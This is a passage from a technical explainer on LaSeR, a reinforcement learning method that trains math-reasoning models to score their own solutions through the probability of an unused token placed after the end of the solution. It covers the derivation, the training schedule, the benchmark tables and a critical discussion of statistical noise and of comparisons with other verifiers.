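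The formula can give scores below 0 or above 1. If the model were certain of the marker, the score would be 2.3. Yang and colleagues clip scores to between 0 and 1, but clipping changes the scores of trained models very little. Across three models and five benchmarks, the lowest score before clipping was −0.085 and the highest was 1.031.

The software could also read the marker's probability one position earlier, where the model is about to produce the end-of-sequence token. The model has already computed the probabilities there, so the score would need no extra step. The marker's reference log-probability at that position is about −28, so a score of 1 corresponds to a log-probability of about −18, or a probability of about 1 in 66 million. But the software draws a token at this position, and Yang and colleagues saw the model occasionally produce the marker during training and carry on writing.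 One of their ordinary training runs, with 1,000 steps of 128 questions and eight solutions per question, produces about a million solutions. At a probability of 1 in 66 million, the marker should almost never appear in a run of that size, so the model had probably overshot its target in some cases. Yang and colleagues suggest excluding very unlikely tokens from the draw, but for now they read the score after the end-of-sequence token.

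In principle, computing the score takes one extra token. The released evaluation code is less efficient because it appends the marker to the finished solution and runs the model over the text again. Avoiding this second pass would require changes to vLLM, the software that generates the solutions.

### A verdict of one token

The formula comes from an argument about a hypothetical training problem. Suppose the model, having finished a solution, has to judge it with a single token $z$. Two tokens count as verdicts, $z_c$ for "correct" and $z_i$ for "incorrect". The reward $\hat r$ is 1 if the verdict matches the truth and 0 for the wrong verdict or for any other token in the vocabulary. The model maximises this reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta_v$:

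$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\left[\hat r(x,y,z)\right] - \beta_v\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x,y)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,y)\bigr)$$

This has the same shape as the objective behind the implicit reward, with a single token in place of a whole solution, so the best policy has the same form:

$$\pi^*(z \mid x,y) = \frac{1}{Z(x,y)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x,y)\,\exp\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y,z)}{\beta_v}\right)$$

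The proof is short enough to give here, following *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026). Writing the reward as $\beta_v \log e^{\hat r/\beta_v}$ lets one merge it with the penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}[\hat r] - \beta_v D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta_v \sum_z \pi(z) \log \frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\, e^{\hat r(z)/\beta_v}} = -\beta_v D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta_v \log Z$$

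The last term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence before it is never negative and is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum, and the objective can't rise above $\beta_v \log Z$.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this formula as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior and the exponentiated reward acts as the evidence. With $\beta_v = 0.1$, the exponentiated reward multiplies the weight of the right verdict by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

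The marker earns 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong, which is exactly the reward $r_v(x,y)$ that the answer-checking program gives the solution itself. Taking logarithms therefore gives

$$r_v(x,y) = \beta_v \log \frac{\pi^*(z_c \mid x,y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_c \mid x,y)} + \beta_v \log Z(x,y)$$

So far everything is exact. To get the last-token score, Yang and colleagues drop the term with $Z$ and replace the reference model's log-probability with a constant.

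### Dropping the partition function

The normalising constant $Z$, or partition function, is usually the obstacle to using this formula. For whole solutions, it is a sum over every text the model could write, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that even estimating it takes a lot of computation. Their training method compares two answers to the same question, so $Z$ cancels, but it doesn't cancel when scoring a single solution.

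*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) shows that if rewards follow a normal distribution and $\beta$ is 0.1, a usable estimate of $Z$ takes about $10^{40}$ samples, because rare, very high rewards dominate the sum. Its method replaces each reward with its rank among the reference model's rewards, so $Z$ is known in advance and doesn't have to be estimated.

Rewards of 0 and 1 are much easier to handle. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates $\beta \log Z$ by sampling several solutions from the reference model and averaging $e^{r/\beta}$. But $\beta \log Z$ is still too large to ignore. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 25 percent of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1. Then $Z$ is about 5,500 and $\beta \log Z$ is 0.86, so the log-ratio of a correct solution accounts for only 0.14 of its reward of 1.

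For a one-token verdict, $Z$ has one term for each token in the vocabulary, and only the right verdict earns a reward. If the reference model gives that verdict probability $p$, then

$$Z = 1 + p\,\bigl(e^{1/\beta_v} - 1\bigr)$$

In the previous example, $Z$ was large because $p$ was large, but here $p$ is tiny. The Qwen marker has an average log-probability of −23.11, so $Z$ is 1.000002 after a right solution, and dropping $Z$ changes the score by 0.0000002. After a wrong solution the right verdict is $z_i$, so $z_i$ must also be rare to keep $Z$ close to 1. Any second unused token will do, and there is no need to specify which, because $z_i$ doesn't appear in the score.

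At this step, the first version of the paper, from October 2025, mistakenly multiplies the probabilities of both verdict tokens by $e^{1/\beta_v}$, though only one of them can be right. The conference version corrects this and adds that $\beta_v$ must have a suitable value. The mistake makes no practical difference with unused tokens.

Yang and colleagues point out that training doesn't teach a model to predict anything after the end-of-sequence token. That may be why even "Yes" is rare there, but unused tokens such as the marker are far rarer. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of tokens that models have hardly seen in training, offers a reason. Training pushes the output vectors of all such tokens in a common direction, away from the average output vector, so the model can reliably give them very negative logits.

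### A constant in place of the reference model

If the model treats an unused token much the same way in every context, the token's log-probability should also vary little between solutions. Yang and colleagues measured this variation on 300 pairs of questions and solutions. The last column gives the standard deviation converted to points of the score at $\beta_v = 0.1$.

| Reference model | Marker | Mean log-probability | Standard deviation | In score points |
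|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unused token | −23.11 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Yes" | −9.13 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| OctoThinker-3B | Unused token | −24.87 | 1.18 | 0.118 |
| OctoThinker-3B | "Yes" | −11.19 | 1.92 | 0.192 |

"Constant" is a fair description for Qwen. Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement every 100 steps up to step 1,000, because the policy's solutions change during training, and the Qwen average stayed stable. The approximation is much rougher for OctoThinker, where the standard deviation is more than a tenth of the whole scale.

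This variation affects where the policy starts but not its target, because training uses the version of the score with the constant in it. OctoThinker is trained to bring the marker's log-probability to −15 after a correct solution, whatever value the reference model would have given for that solution.

The constant also halves the computation needed for the score, because the software doesn't have to run every solution through the reference model as well. Yang and colleagues compared the two versions on Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B after 200 training steps. The average balanced F1 was 79.4 with the constant and 79.3 without it, and solving accuracy was 45.1 percent with it and 45.0 percent without it.

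### Why the marker isn't "Yes"

An ordinary word seems the more natural choice for the verdict, and Yang and colleagues use "Yes" and "No" as examples in their derivation. The table below applies the exact formula to their measurements for Qwen2.5-7B, a calculation they don't report. It shows what the ideal policy would do after a correct solution, and what the simplified score, which leaves out $Z$, would then be.

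| Marker | $\beta_v$ | $Z$ | Probability of the marker | Simplified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused token | 0.1 | 1.000002 | 0.000002 | 1.000 |
| Unused token | 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.043 | 0.998 |
| "Yes" | 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| "Yes" | 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.016 | 0.997 |

With "Yes" and $\beta_v = 0.1$, the argument fails. $Z$ is 3.4, so the simplified score of a right solution is 0.88 even for a perfect verifier. No policy can reach a target of 1, because that would require a log-probability of −9.13 + 10 = 0.87, which means a probability of 2.4. The highest possible score, for a model that is certain to say "Yes", is 0.91. Training towards a target of 1 would therefore keep pushing the probability of "Yes" up without the error ever reaching zero.

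The table also shows that "Yes" can work as the marker. At $\beta_v = 0.2$ its log-probability only has to rise by 5, and $Z$ is close to 1 again. In general, $1/\beta_v$, the rise needed for a right solution, has to stay well below the marker's initial distance from a log-probability of zero. That distance is 23 for an unused token and 9 for "Yes", so an unused token leaves much more room.

The unused token's probability also has to stay small. At $\beta_v = 0.05$, $Z$ is still near 1, but the token's probability after a right solution would be about 4 percent. Yang and colleagues expect a probability that large to interfere with the model's ability to solve problems. The software never samples the token, so the harm would presumably come through the shared weights. Raising the token's probability from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 25 takes a large change to the final hidden state or the output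 matrix, and the model uses both to generate every other token.

Another argument against using words comes from Zhuang and colleagues, who chose a separate numerical output for their verifier because a word like "correct" comes with habits of use unrelated to the solution being graded. An unused token largely avoids this problem too, since the model has no habits of use for it.

Unused tokens can be slow to learn, but this probably doesn't affect the last-token score, which uses only one of them, and only as an output. *To See the Unseen* (2026) found the difficulty in a task that required a model to tell many nearly identical tokens apart. The vectors of the 99 unused tokens in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, are more similar to each other than those of ordinary tokens. When a one-billion-parameter Gemma model learned logic problems with 80 adjectives or letter symbols as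 predicates, it reached about 90 percent accuracy in under 500 steps, compared with about 5,000 steps when the predicates were unused tokens.

### Other rewards

The choice of 1 and 0 as rewards isn't essential. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues let a right verdict earn any value $\hat r_c$ and everything else a lower value $\hat r_i$. If the verdict tokens are rare enough, $Z$ is then about $e^{\hat r_i/\beta_v}$ and $\beta_v \log Z$ is about $\hat r_i$. For the marker this gives

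$$\beta_v \log \frac{\pi^*(z_c \mid x,y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_c \mid x,y)} \approx \begin{cases} \hat r_c - \hat r_i & \text{if the solution is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The marker's log-probability stays at the reference model's value after a wrong solution and rises above it by $(\hat r_c - \hat r_i)/\beta_v$ after a right one. Only this ratio matters, so rewards of 1 and −1 with $\beta_v = 0.2$ give the same rise of 10 as rewards of 1 and 0 with $\beta_v = 0.1$.

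Yang and colleagues use the general form to relate their method to ordinary classification training, which drives the marker's probability to 1 after correct solutions. They describe this as the limit of their solution as $\beta_v$ shrinks, but that is strictly true only of the exact formula. The simplified formula, which omits $Z$, would give a value for the probability that exceeds 1 and keeps growing as $\beta_v$ shrinks.

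They also count an earlier method, *ReVISE* (2025), as a special case. In that method, the model follows a solution with either the end-of-sequence token or a special token that makes it refine its reasoning, and the gap between the two probabilities measures its confidence. Those probabilities have to be large because they determine what the model does next, whereas the marker's probability can stay tiny because the model never needs to produce it.

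### An optimum that training has to reach

Yang and colleagues summarise their result by saying that a solution's true reward equals its last-token score. This equality holds for the ideal policy $\pi^*$, whose definition contains the true reward, so it does not show that a reasoning model can already tell whether its solutions are right. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the log-ratio is zero and every solution, right or wrong, scores about 0. P(True) can tell solutions apart without any special training because its prompt is a question about correctness, written in words the model has already learned.

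Ordinary reinforcement learning on the verification task would almost certainly not reach the optimum, because the reference model generates the marker only once in about 10 billion attempts. In a run of a million solutions with one verdict each, the chance of generating it even once is about 1 in 10,000.

Regression avoids this problem. Matrenok and colleagues write the general version as a squared error between the two sides of the formula for the reward:

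$$\left(r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

The formula holds for any text $y$, whether or not the policy wrote it. The software can also compute the marker's log-probability without sampling the marker. With $Z = 1$ and the constant in place, the error for a single solution becomes $(r_s - r_v)^2$. Yang and colleagues add a weighted average of these errors to the solver's usual training objective.

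This loss covers only one token. It doesn't require the policy to raise $z_i$ after a wrong solution or to keep all other tokens in their original proportions, as the ideal verifier does. A policy could therefore have perfect scores without being the optimum of the verification problem.

The ideal verifier would also almost never give a verdict, which Yang and colleagues don't mention. After a right solution, it outputs "correct" about twice in a million attempts and some irrelevant token otherwise. Because verdicts are so rare, $Z$ is close to 1, and the best attainable value, $\beta_v \log Z$, is only 0.0000002. A verifier that always answered correctly without a penalty would score 1. The log-probability of "correct" still differs by 10 between right and wrong solutions, but the verdict would hardly ever appear in the model's output.

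### The marker's row as a regression head

One can also describe the score without any reinforcement learning. A language model computes each logit by multiplying its last hidden state $h$ with one row of its output matrix. If $w_c$ is the marker's row and $w_v$ is the row of token $v$, the score is

$$r_s = \beta_v\left(w_c \cdot h - \log \sum_v e^{w_v \cdot h} - c_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The score works much like the regression head that Zhuang and colleagues add to their solver. The marker's row provides the weights, $\beta_v$ is the gain, and $-\beta_v c_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is 2.3 for Qwen, is the offset. The only unusual part is the sum over the vocabulary, which lets training raise the score either by raising the marker's logit or by lowering the logits of the tokens that dominate the sum.

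As long as the marker is rare, it contributes almost nothing to that sum, so each unit added to its logit adds almost exactly $\beta_v$ to the score. The score is therefore nearly linear in the marker's logit, which is convenient for regression. For a token with a probability of 0.7, a small increase in the logit raises the log-probability by only 30 percent as much as it would for a rare token, and the effect vanishes as the probability approaches 1.

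Using a special token in this way is older than Yang and colleagues' derivation. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained models from the GPT-3 family to judge solutions to grade-school math problems. Their verifier's output was the logit of one special token, shifted and scaled by two learned parameters, and they trained it with squared error. Switching to cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, made a negligible difference.

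Cobbe and colleagues used a separate model as the verifier, though it started as a copy of the solver. They kept the two apart to prevent the solver from overfitting, but noted that combining them should be possible in principle. Yang and colleagues combine them and train the score only at the end of the solution. Cobbe and colleagues got better results from a verifier that made a prediction after every token, because the version with a single prediction soon overfitted. Overfitting may be less of a danger in reinforcement learning, where the policy writes new solutions at every training step.

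If the score is treated as a regression, squared error also pushes it towards the probability that a solution is correct when the model can't judge the solution with certainty. Suppose that 70 percent of a group of solutions that the model can't distinguish are correct. Giving each a score of 0.7 results in an average squared error of 0.21, the lowest possible, while a score of 1 results in 0.30.

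When a solution's correctness is uncertain, the hypothetical verification problem gives the same score as the regression, provided the verdict tokens are rare. Yang and colleagues don't work out this case. Suppose the solution has a 70 percent chance of being right, given the verifier's information. The marker's expected reward is then 0.7, so the ideal policy multiplies the marker's probability by $e^{0.7/\beta_v}$, which makes the score 0.7.

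In the main experiments, which use no KL penalty of either kind, $\beta_v$ is only a scale factor. It determines how far the marker's log-probability has to move to change the score from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues found that values between 0.1 and 0.5 made little difference to how well the model learned the score, as expected of a scale factor. One could arrive at the same loss without the derivation by picking an unused token, a gain and an offset. The derivation still helps in choosing them, because it shows that a change in the marker's log-probability can be large enough to encode the verdict without visibly affecting the model's output.

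The score needs a correction before it can be read as the probability that a solution is right, because Yang and colleagues weight the errors so that the right solutions together count as much as the wrong ones in each training step, however many there are of each. If a quarter of the solutions in a step are right, each right one counts three times as much as each wrong one. The best score for a solution with a 25 percent chance of being right is then 0.5.

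## Training the score together with the solver

Yang and colleagues' algorithm, LaSeR (reinforcement learning with last-token self-rewarding), trains the solver and its score in a single run by adding one term to an ordinary reinforcement learning loss. Their questions come from DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 math problems with known answers, and they use GRPO for their main runs.

### One training step

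In each step, the policy writes eight solutions to each of 128 questions, 1,024 in total, with each solution up to 8,192 tokens long. A rule-based checker gives a solution a reward of 1 if both the final answer and its format are right, and 0 otherwise. The software turns these rewards into advantages and computes the GRPO loss. Up to this point, the step is the same as in ordinary training.

The software then compares the last-token score $r_s$ of every solution with its reward. If $N_c$ of the solutions are right and $N_i$ are wrong, the loss on the score is

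$$l = \frac{1}{2N_c}\sum_{\text{right}} (r_s - 1)^2 + \frac{1}{2N_i}\sum_{\text{wrong}} r_s^2$$

and the policy's weights change so as to reduce

$$L = L_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \alpha\, l, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

The score loss averages the squared error separately over correct and incorrect solutions, then weights the two averages equally. Before training, every score is about 0, so the loss is about 0.5. Giving every solution a score of 0.5 would lower the loss to 0.25, so only a loss below 0.25 shows that the scores depend on the solutions.

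Without the equal weighting, the policy could lower the loss by favoring whichever class of solution, right or wrong, is more common. If 70 percent of the solutions in a step are right, the best constant score is 0.7. A policy that gave every solution this score would mark them all as right, because 0.7 is above the cut-off of 0.5, and its balanced F1 would be 0. Yang and colleagues trained Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B for 200 steps with and without the weighting. With it, the model's accuracy in grading right and wrong solutions was more balanced, and its solving accuracy stayed high.

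LaSeR's score loss doesn't reward the policy for writing solutions that are easy to judge, because the algorithm treats the solutions as fixed when it computes that loss. Yang and colleagues write the objective differently, with the squared error next to the reward inside an average over the policy's own solutions. Taken literally, that objective would favour solutions that are obviously right or obviously wrong, much like the empty programs that Singh and colleagues had to guard against. At first, the algorithm computes the advantages from the checker's rewards alone, and it mixes in the score only later in the run, with a weight of 0.1. In FABSVer, by contrast, a wrong verdict halves the reward for a right solution, and Pan and colleagues argue that this link makes the model learn both solving and judging better.

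### A marker in place of padding

Computing the score during training takes no extra pass through the model. After the policy writes its solutions, the training software normally runs the model over them anyway to get each token's log-probability. To process many solutions together, it extends the shorter ones to a common length with padding tokens and ignores the results at those positions.

Yang and colleagues replace the first padding token after each solution with the marker. The forward pass that computes the solution's log-probabilities then computes the marker's as well. Each token's log-probability depends only on the tokens before it, so adding the marker doesn't change those of the solution.

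### Two warm-up phases

LaSeR doesn't switch everything on at once. The schedule depends on whether the starting model has already been through reinforcement learning:

| Starting model | Solving only | Solving and score loss | Score also mixed into the advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B and Qwen2.5-7B | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–400 | Steps 401–1,000 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | None | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–500 |

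The first phase lets a base model learn to solve problems before it learns to judge its solutions. OctoThinker-3B starts with an average accuracy of only 2 percent on the test benchmarks. If it did as badly on the training questions, a step would contain about 20 correct solutions, and the equal weighting would make half of the score loss depend on them. Each would count about 49 times as much as a wrong solution. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B can skip the first phase because it has already been trained with reinforcement learning.

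The second phase gives the score time to become accurate before it affects the advantages. An untrained score would only add noise to them.

### Why a rare marker spares the solver

Even after a correct solution, the marker's target log-probability is only −13 for the Qwen models, which leaves 99.9998 percent of the probability to the other tokens. The model's prediction after the end of the solution can therefore stay almost the same. As a result, training the score does little harm to the solver, which uses the same weights to write solutions.

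The usual way to train a classifier would require a much larger change. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single solution is

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\,r_v \log \pi_\theta(z_c \mid x,y) - (1 - r_v)\log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid x,y)$$

This loss reaches zero only if the model gives $z_c$ a probability of 1 after right solutions and $z_i$, the token for "incorrect", a probability of 1 after wrong ones. If a marker's log-probability starts at −23, it would have to rise by 23 instead of 10, leaving no probability for any other token at that position.

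Yang and colleagues compared the two losses on Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B over 200 steps, with a weight of 0.1 for each. Cross-entropy markedly lowered the training rewards, meaning the model solved fewer training problems. The cross-entropy loss also fell extremely slowly.

The comparison is not quite even, however. For a right solution, the derivatives of the two losses with respect to the marker's log-probability are

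$$-2\beta_v(1 - r_s) \quad \text{for squared error}, \qquad -1 \quad \text{for cross-entropy}$$

With $\beta_v = 0.1$ and a score of 0, the squared error's gradient is −0.2 and cross-entropy's is −1, so cross-entropy initially pushes the marker's probability up five times as hard, ignoring class weights. Its push also stays constant, while the squared error's push fades as the score approaches 1. Some of the damage may therefore come from the strength of the push rather than the target of 1. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 gives the squared error the same initial push as cross-entropy had, and Yang and colleagues found that this also hurt solving. A run with cross-entropy at a weight of 0.02 would help separate the two explanations, but they don't report one.

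### Choosing the settings

To choose $\alpha$ and $\beta_v$, Yang and colleagues ran short tests of about 150 steps on Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. They tried score-loss weights of 0.1 and 0.5, and the larger weight hurt the training rewards more. This is the clearest sign in their experiments that solving and scoring compete during training. The score takes little compute, but giving its loss too much weight makes the solver worse.

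The scale $\beta_v$ mattered little between 0.1 and 0.5. Based on a calculation, harm is expected at 0.05, where the marker's probability would reach about 5 percent, but none of the plotted runs uses that value.

$\beta_v$ should also have an upper limit, because a larger value magnifies any variation in the marker's log-probability that is unrelated to correctness. For OctoThinker-3B, the standard deviation under the reference model grows from 0.12 score points at $\beta_v = 0.1$ to 0.59 at $\beta_v = 0.5$. The policy would have to learn to cancel most of this variation. Yang and colleagues say that the other two starting models gave similar results after their first warm-up phase, but they plot only the runs on Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, whose reference value hardly varies.

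### Does it make the solver better?

Yang and colleagues report that LaSeR also improves the solver. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks: MATH500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, AMC23 (from an easier American competition) and OlympiadBench. The average for OctoThinker-3B leaves out the two AIME tests because the model solves too few of their problems. These are small models, and the benchmarks are now largely too easy for the strongest models of late 2026.

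| Starting model and algorithm | Before training | Ordinary training | LaSeR | LaSeR without mixed-in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B, GRPO | 2.0 | 30.8 | 32.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 14.8 | 41.8 | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, GRPO | 44.0 | 45.0 | 45.5 | 45.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, PPO | 44.0 | 43.8 | 44.6 | Not reported |

LaSeR has the higher average in all four comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.0 points. Yang and colleagues added the PPO experiment for the conference version, and it shows that the method also works with an older algorithm. But ordinary PPO training made this model slightly worse, and LaSeR improved it by only 0.6 points, which accounts for most of LaSeR's lead there.

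They suggest two reasons for the gains. Training the model to assess its solution at the last token may improve its calibration and so help it learn, and mixing the scores into the advantages may give it more information about each solution than a reward of 1 or 0. The last column of the table shows the results without this mixing. OctoThinker-3B still gains 1.6 points and Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B gains 0.4, but Qwen2.5-7B loses 0.7 and does worse than with GRPO on four of the five benchmarks. This is weak evidence that learning to judge solutions is enough to make a model better at writing them.

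Results on individual benchmarks are less consistent than the averages. The next table shows LaSeR's accuracy minus that of ordinary training, in percentage points. The last row instead compares the two 200-step LaSeR runs on Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, with and without the constant reference value.

| Comparison | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B, GRPO | +3.3 | +1.7 | – | – | +0.9 |
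| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | +0.3 | +2.2 | −0.8 | +1.9 | +0.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, GRPO | −0.3 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, PPO | +0.8 | +2.6 | −1.3 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Constant against exact reference value | +1.5 | +0.4 | +1.5 | −1.1 | −1.8 |

Accuracy went up in 15 of the 18 comparisons with ordinary training. It fell for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME, from 16.2 to 15.4 percent, and on the same test with PPO, from 16.7 to 15.4. The two runs in the last row differ by more than a point on four of the five benchmarks, although using the constant should have almost no effect on solving. So a gain or loss of about a point on a single benchmark means very little.

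### How much of the gain could be chance

Yang and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars, so readers have to estimate the noise in their results from other evidence. Some of the noise comes from evaluation, because a model gives different solutions each time. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each. On small tests such as the AIME, single evaluations had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluations.

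Yang and colleagues sample 32 solutions per problem on the small tests, AMC23 and the AIME, but only two per problem on MATH500 and OlympiadBench, which have hundreds of problems each. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a paper on training models to criticise their own reasoning steps, reports a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 6 points for evaluations of one model on the 2024 AIME with eight solutions per problem. Using 32 solutions instead of eight should halve the noise in single-attempt accuracy.

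Averaging over benchmarks reduces the noise further. Sampling alone gives the difference between two 7-billion-parameter models' five-benchmark averages a standard deviation of at most about 0.8 points, as calculated from the numbers of solutions. LaSeR's gains for these models are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 points.

This calculation leaves out the noise from training. Two runs with the same settings can produce different models because they train on different sampled solutions. LaSeR's largest average gain is two points. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, gives a two-point accuracy gain from a single run as an example of an indefensible claim, because results vary too much between runs.

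All four comparisons show a gain. If LaSeR had no effect and each comparison were equally likely to go either way, this would happen one time in 16, so the result is suggestive but not strong evidence. Counting the 18 benchmark results separately would exaggerate the evidence, because results from the same training run are not independent.

The finding that LaSeR does little harm to solving is easier to believe, and it matters more for a method meant to produce a score. Training both tasks together could have hurt solving. When Chen and colleagues trained models on solutions and written verdicts in the same step, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.2 percent, compared with 38.9 percent after training on solutions alone. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 28.5 percent either way, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 0.9 points. LaSeR also trains both tasks in the same step,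 but its second task covers a single token per solution and needs only a small change in that token's probability.

Yang and colleagues also tried LaSeR outside mathematics, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model for 800 steps on general reasoning questions. A separate 1.5-billion-parameter language model graded the answers, and they did not use the last-token scores to compute the advantages. Average accuracy on two tests of general and scientific knowledge was about the same as with GRPO.

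## How well the score separates right answers from wrong ones

Yang and colleagues tested the score on the same five mathematics benchmarks they used to measure solving, and the table gives the balanced F1. For comparison, the models from the ordinary GRPO runs wrote a self-check of each solution in response to a second prompt. Each model judged only its own solutions, and solutions without a final answer didn't count. The numbers are mainly useful for comparing methods, because the solvers are small and the benchmarks are largely too easy for the strongest models of late 2026.

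| Model and verdict | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B, written self-check | 56.9 | 47.3 | – | – | 48.8 | 51.0 |
| OctoThinker-3B, last-token score | 73.6 | 70.2 | – | – | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, written self-check | 54.6 | 59.7 | 36.6 | 41.5 | 53.5 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, last-token score | 83.2 | 82.5 | 79.6 | 74.3 | 78.3 | 79.6 |
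| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, written self-check | 57.1 | 44.8 | 14.6 | 28.1 | 49.5 | 38.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, last-token score | 87.2 | 79.7 | 64.6 | 77.7 | 78.7 | 77.6 |

The last-token score beats the written self-check in every comparison, by 17 to 50 points. With PPO instead of GRPO, the averages for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B are 33.2 for the written self-check and 80.3 for the last-token score.

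### A baseline with no training in verification

These gaps overstate the method's advantage, because the GRPO models had no training in verification. Their average scores are no better than guessing. A judge that approves a random share $q$ of all solutions is right about a share $q$ of the correct ones and $1-q$ of the incorrect ones, so its balanced F1 is $2q(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1/2$, where it equals 50 percent.

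A judge with a balanced F1 below 50 can still do better than chance. One can roughly estimate how often a judge approves right and wrong solutions from its F1, its plain accuracy and the share of solutions that are right. On the 2025 AIME, the GRPO-trained Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B approved about 17 percent of its right solutions and 10 percent of its wrong ones. That is better than chance, but the model rejected so many right solutions that its F1 was only 28.1. On the 2024 AIME, it approved about 8 percent of its right solutions and 20 percent of its wrong ones, which is worse than chance. LaSeR is much less prone to favouring one verdict, because its loss gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. Some of its gain in F1 therefore comes from a better cut-off rather than better separation of right and wrong solutions.

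A larger model without this training doesn't necessarily grade its own answers better. In the comparison by Pan and colleagues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 13.3 percent of the 2024 AIME problems and judged its own answers correctly only 33.3 percent of the time. Rejecting every answer would have been correct 86.7 percent of the time.

A fairer opponent would be a model that had learned to write verdicts. Yang and colleagues don't test one, but the results of Pan and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Both teams started from Qwen2.5-7B and reported plain verdict accuracy on four of the same benchmarks:

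| Method | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written self-check after GRPO, no training in verification | 76.5 | 61.1 | 60.4 | 54.6 | 63.2 |
| RISE, trained written self-check | 83.8 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 65.9 | 74.3 |
| FABSVer, trained written self-check | 88.3 | 76.9 | 85.8 | 70.1 | 80.3 |
| LaSeR, last-token score | 88.0 | 81.5 | 92.2 | 79.5 | 85.3 |

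LaSeR's lead shrinks from 22 points to 5 when the written self-check comes from FABSVer. The 5-point lead is uncertain because the teams trained their models on different problems and each model judged its own solutions. On the 2024 AIME, FABSVer scored 85.8 percent, slightly less than it would have scored by rejecting every solution, while LaSeR scored 92.2 percent, about 8 points more than it would have scored by doing the same. The last-token score therefore seems at least as accurate as a trained written self-check, though it takes one token instead of a written argument.

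### Ready-made verifiers

Yang and colleagues also compared the score with three external verifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team. Two are process reward models with 7 billion parameters each, and the third is a reward model with 72 billion. All of them judged the solutions written by the LaSeR-trained models. The table gives average balanced F1.

| Judge | Solutions by OctoThinker-3B | Solutions by Qwen2.5-7B | Solutions by Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B |
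|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 71.5 | 55.3 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 69.5 | 77.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 77.9 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
| The solver's own last-token score | 72.5 | 79.6 | 77.6 |

For the two 7-billion-parameter solvers, the last-token score separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as a verifier ten times as large. For the 3-billion-parameter solver, the large verifier leads by 5.4 points. Nearly all of this lead comes from MATH500, where the verifier gets 89.2 and the last-token score gets 73.6. On OlympiadBench, the last-token score is slightly better, at 73.6 against 72.9.

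The weakest verifier, PRM800K, has a lower F1 than random guessing on the solutions of Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. Its scores are probably more informative than this suggests, because it was the best of Zhuang and colleagues' five external verifiers when they weighted votes among a 32-billion-parameter solver's answers to the 2025 AIME. The low F1 more plausibly comes from a poor cut-off for these solutions, though Yang and colleagues don't say how they turned the external verifiers' scores into verdicts. Choosing each verifier's cut-off on a few hundred of the solver's own solutions might raise its F1 considerably. LaSeR in effect gets this adjustment from its training.

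### A verifier trained on the same solutions

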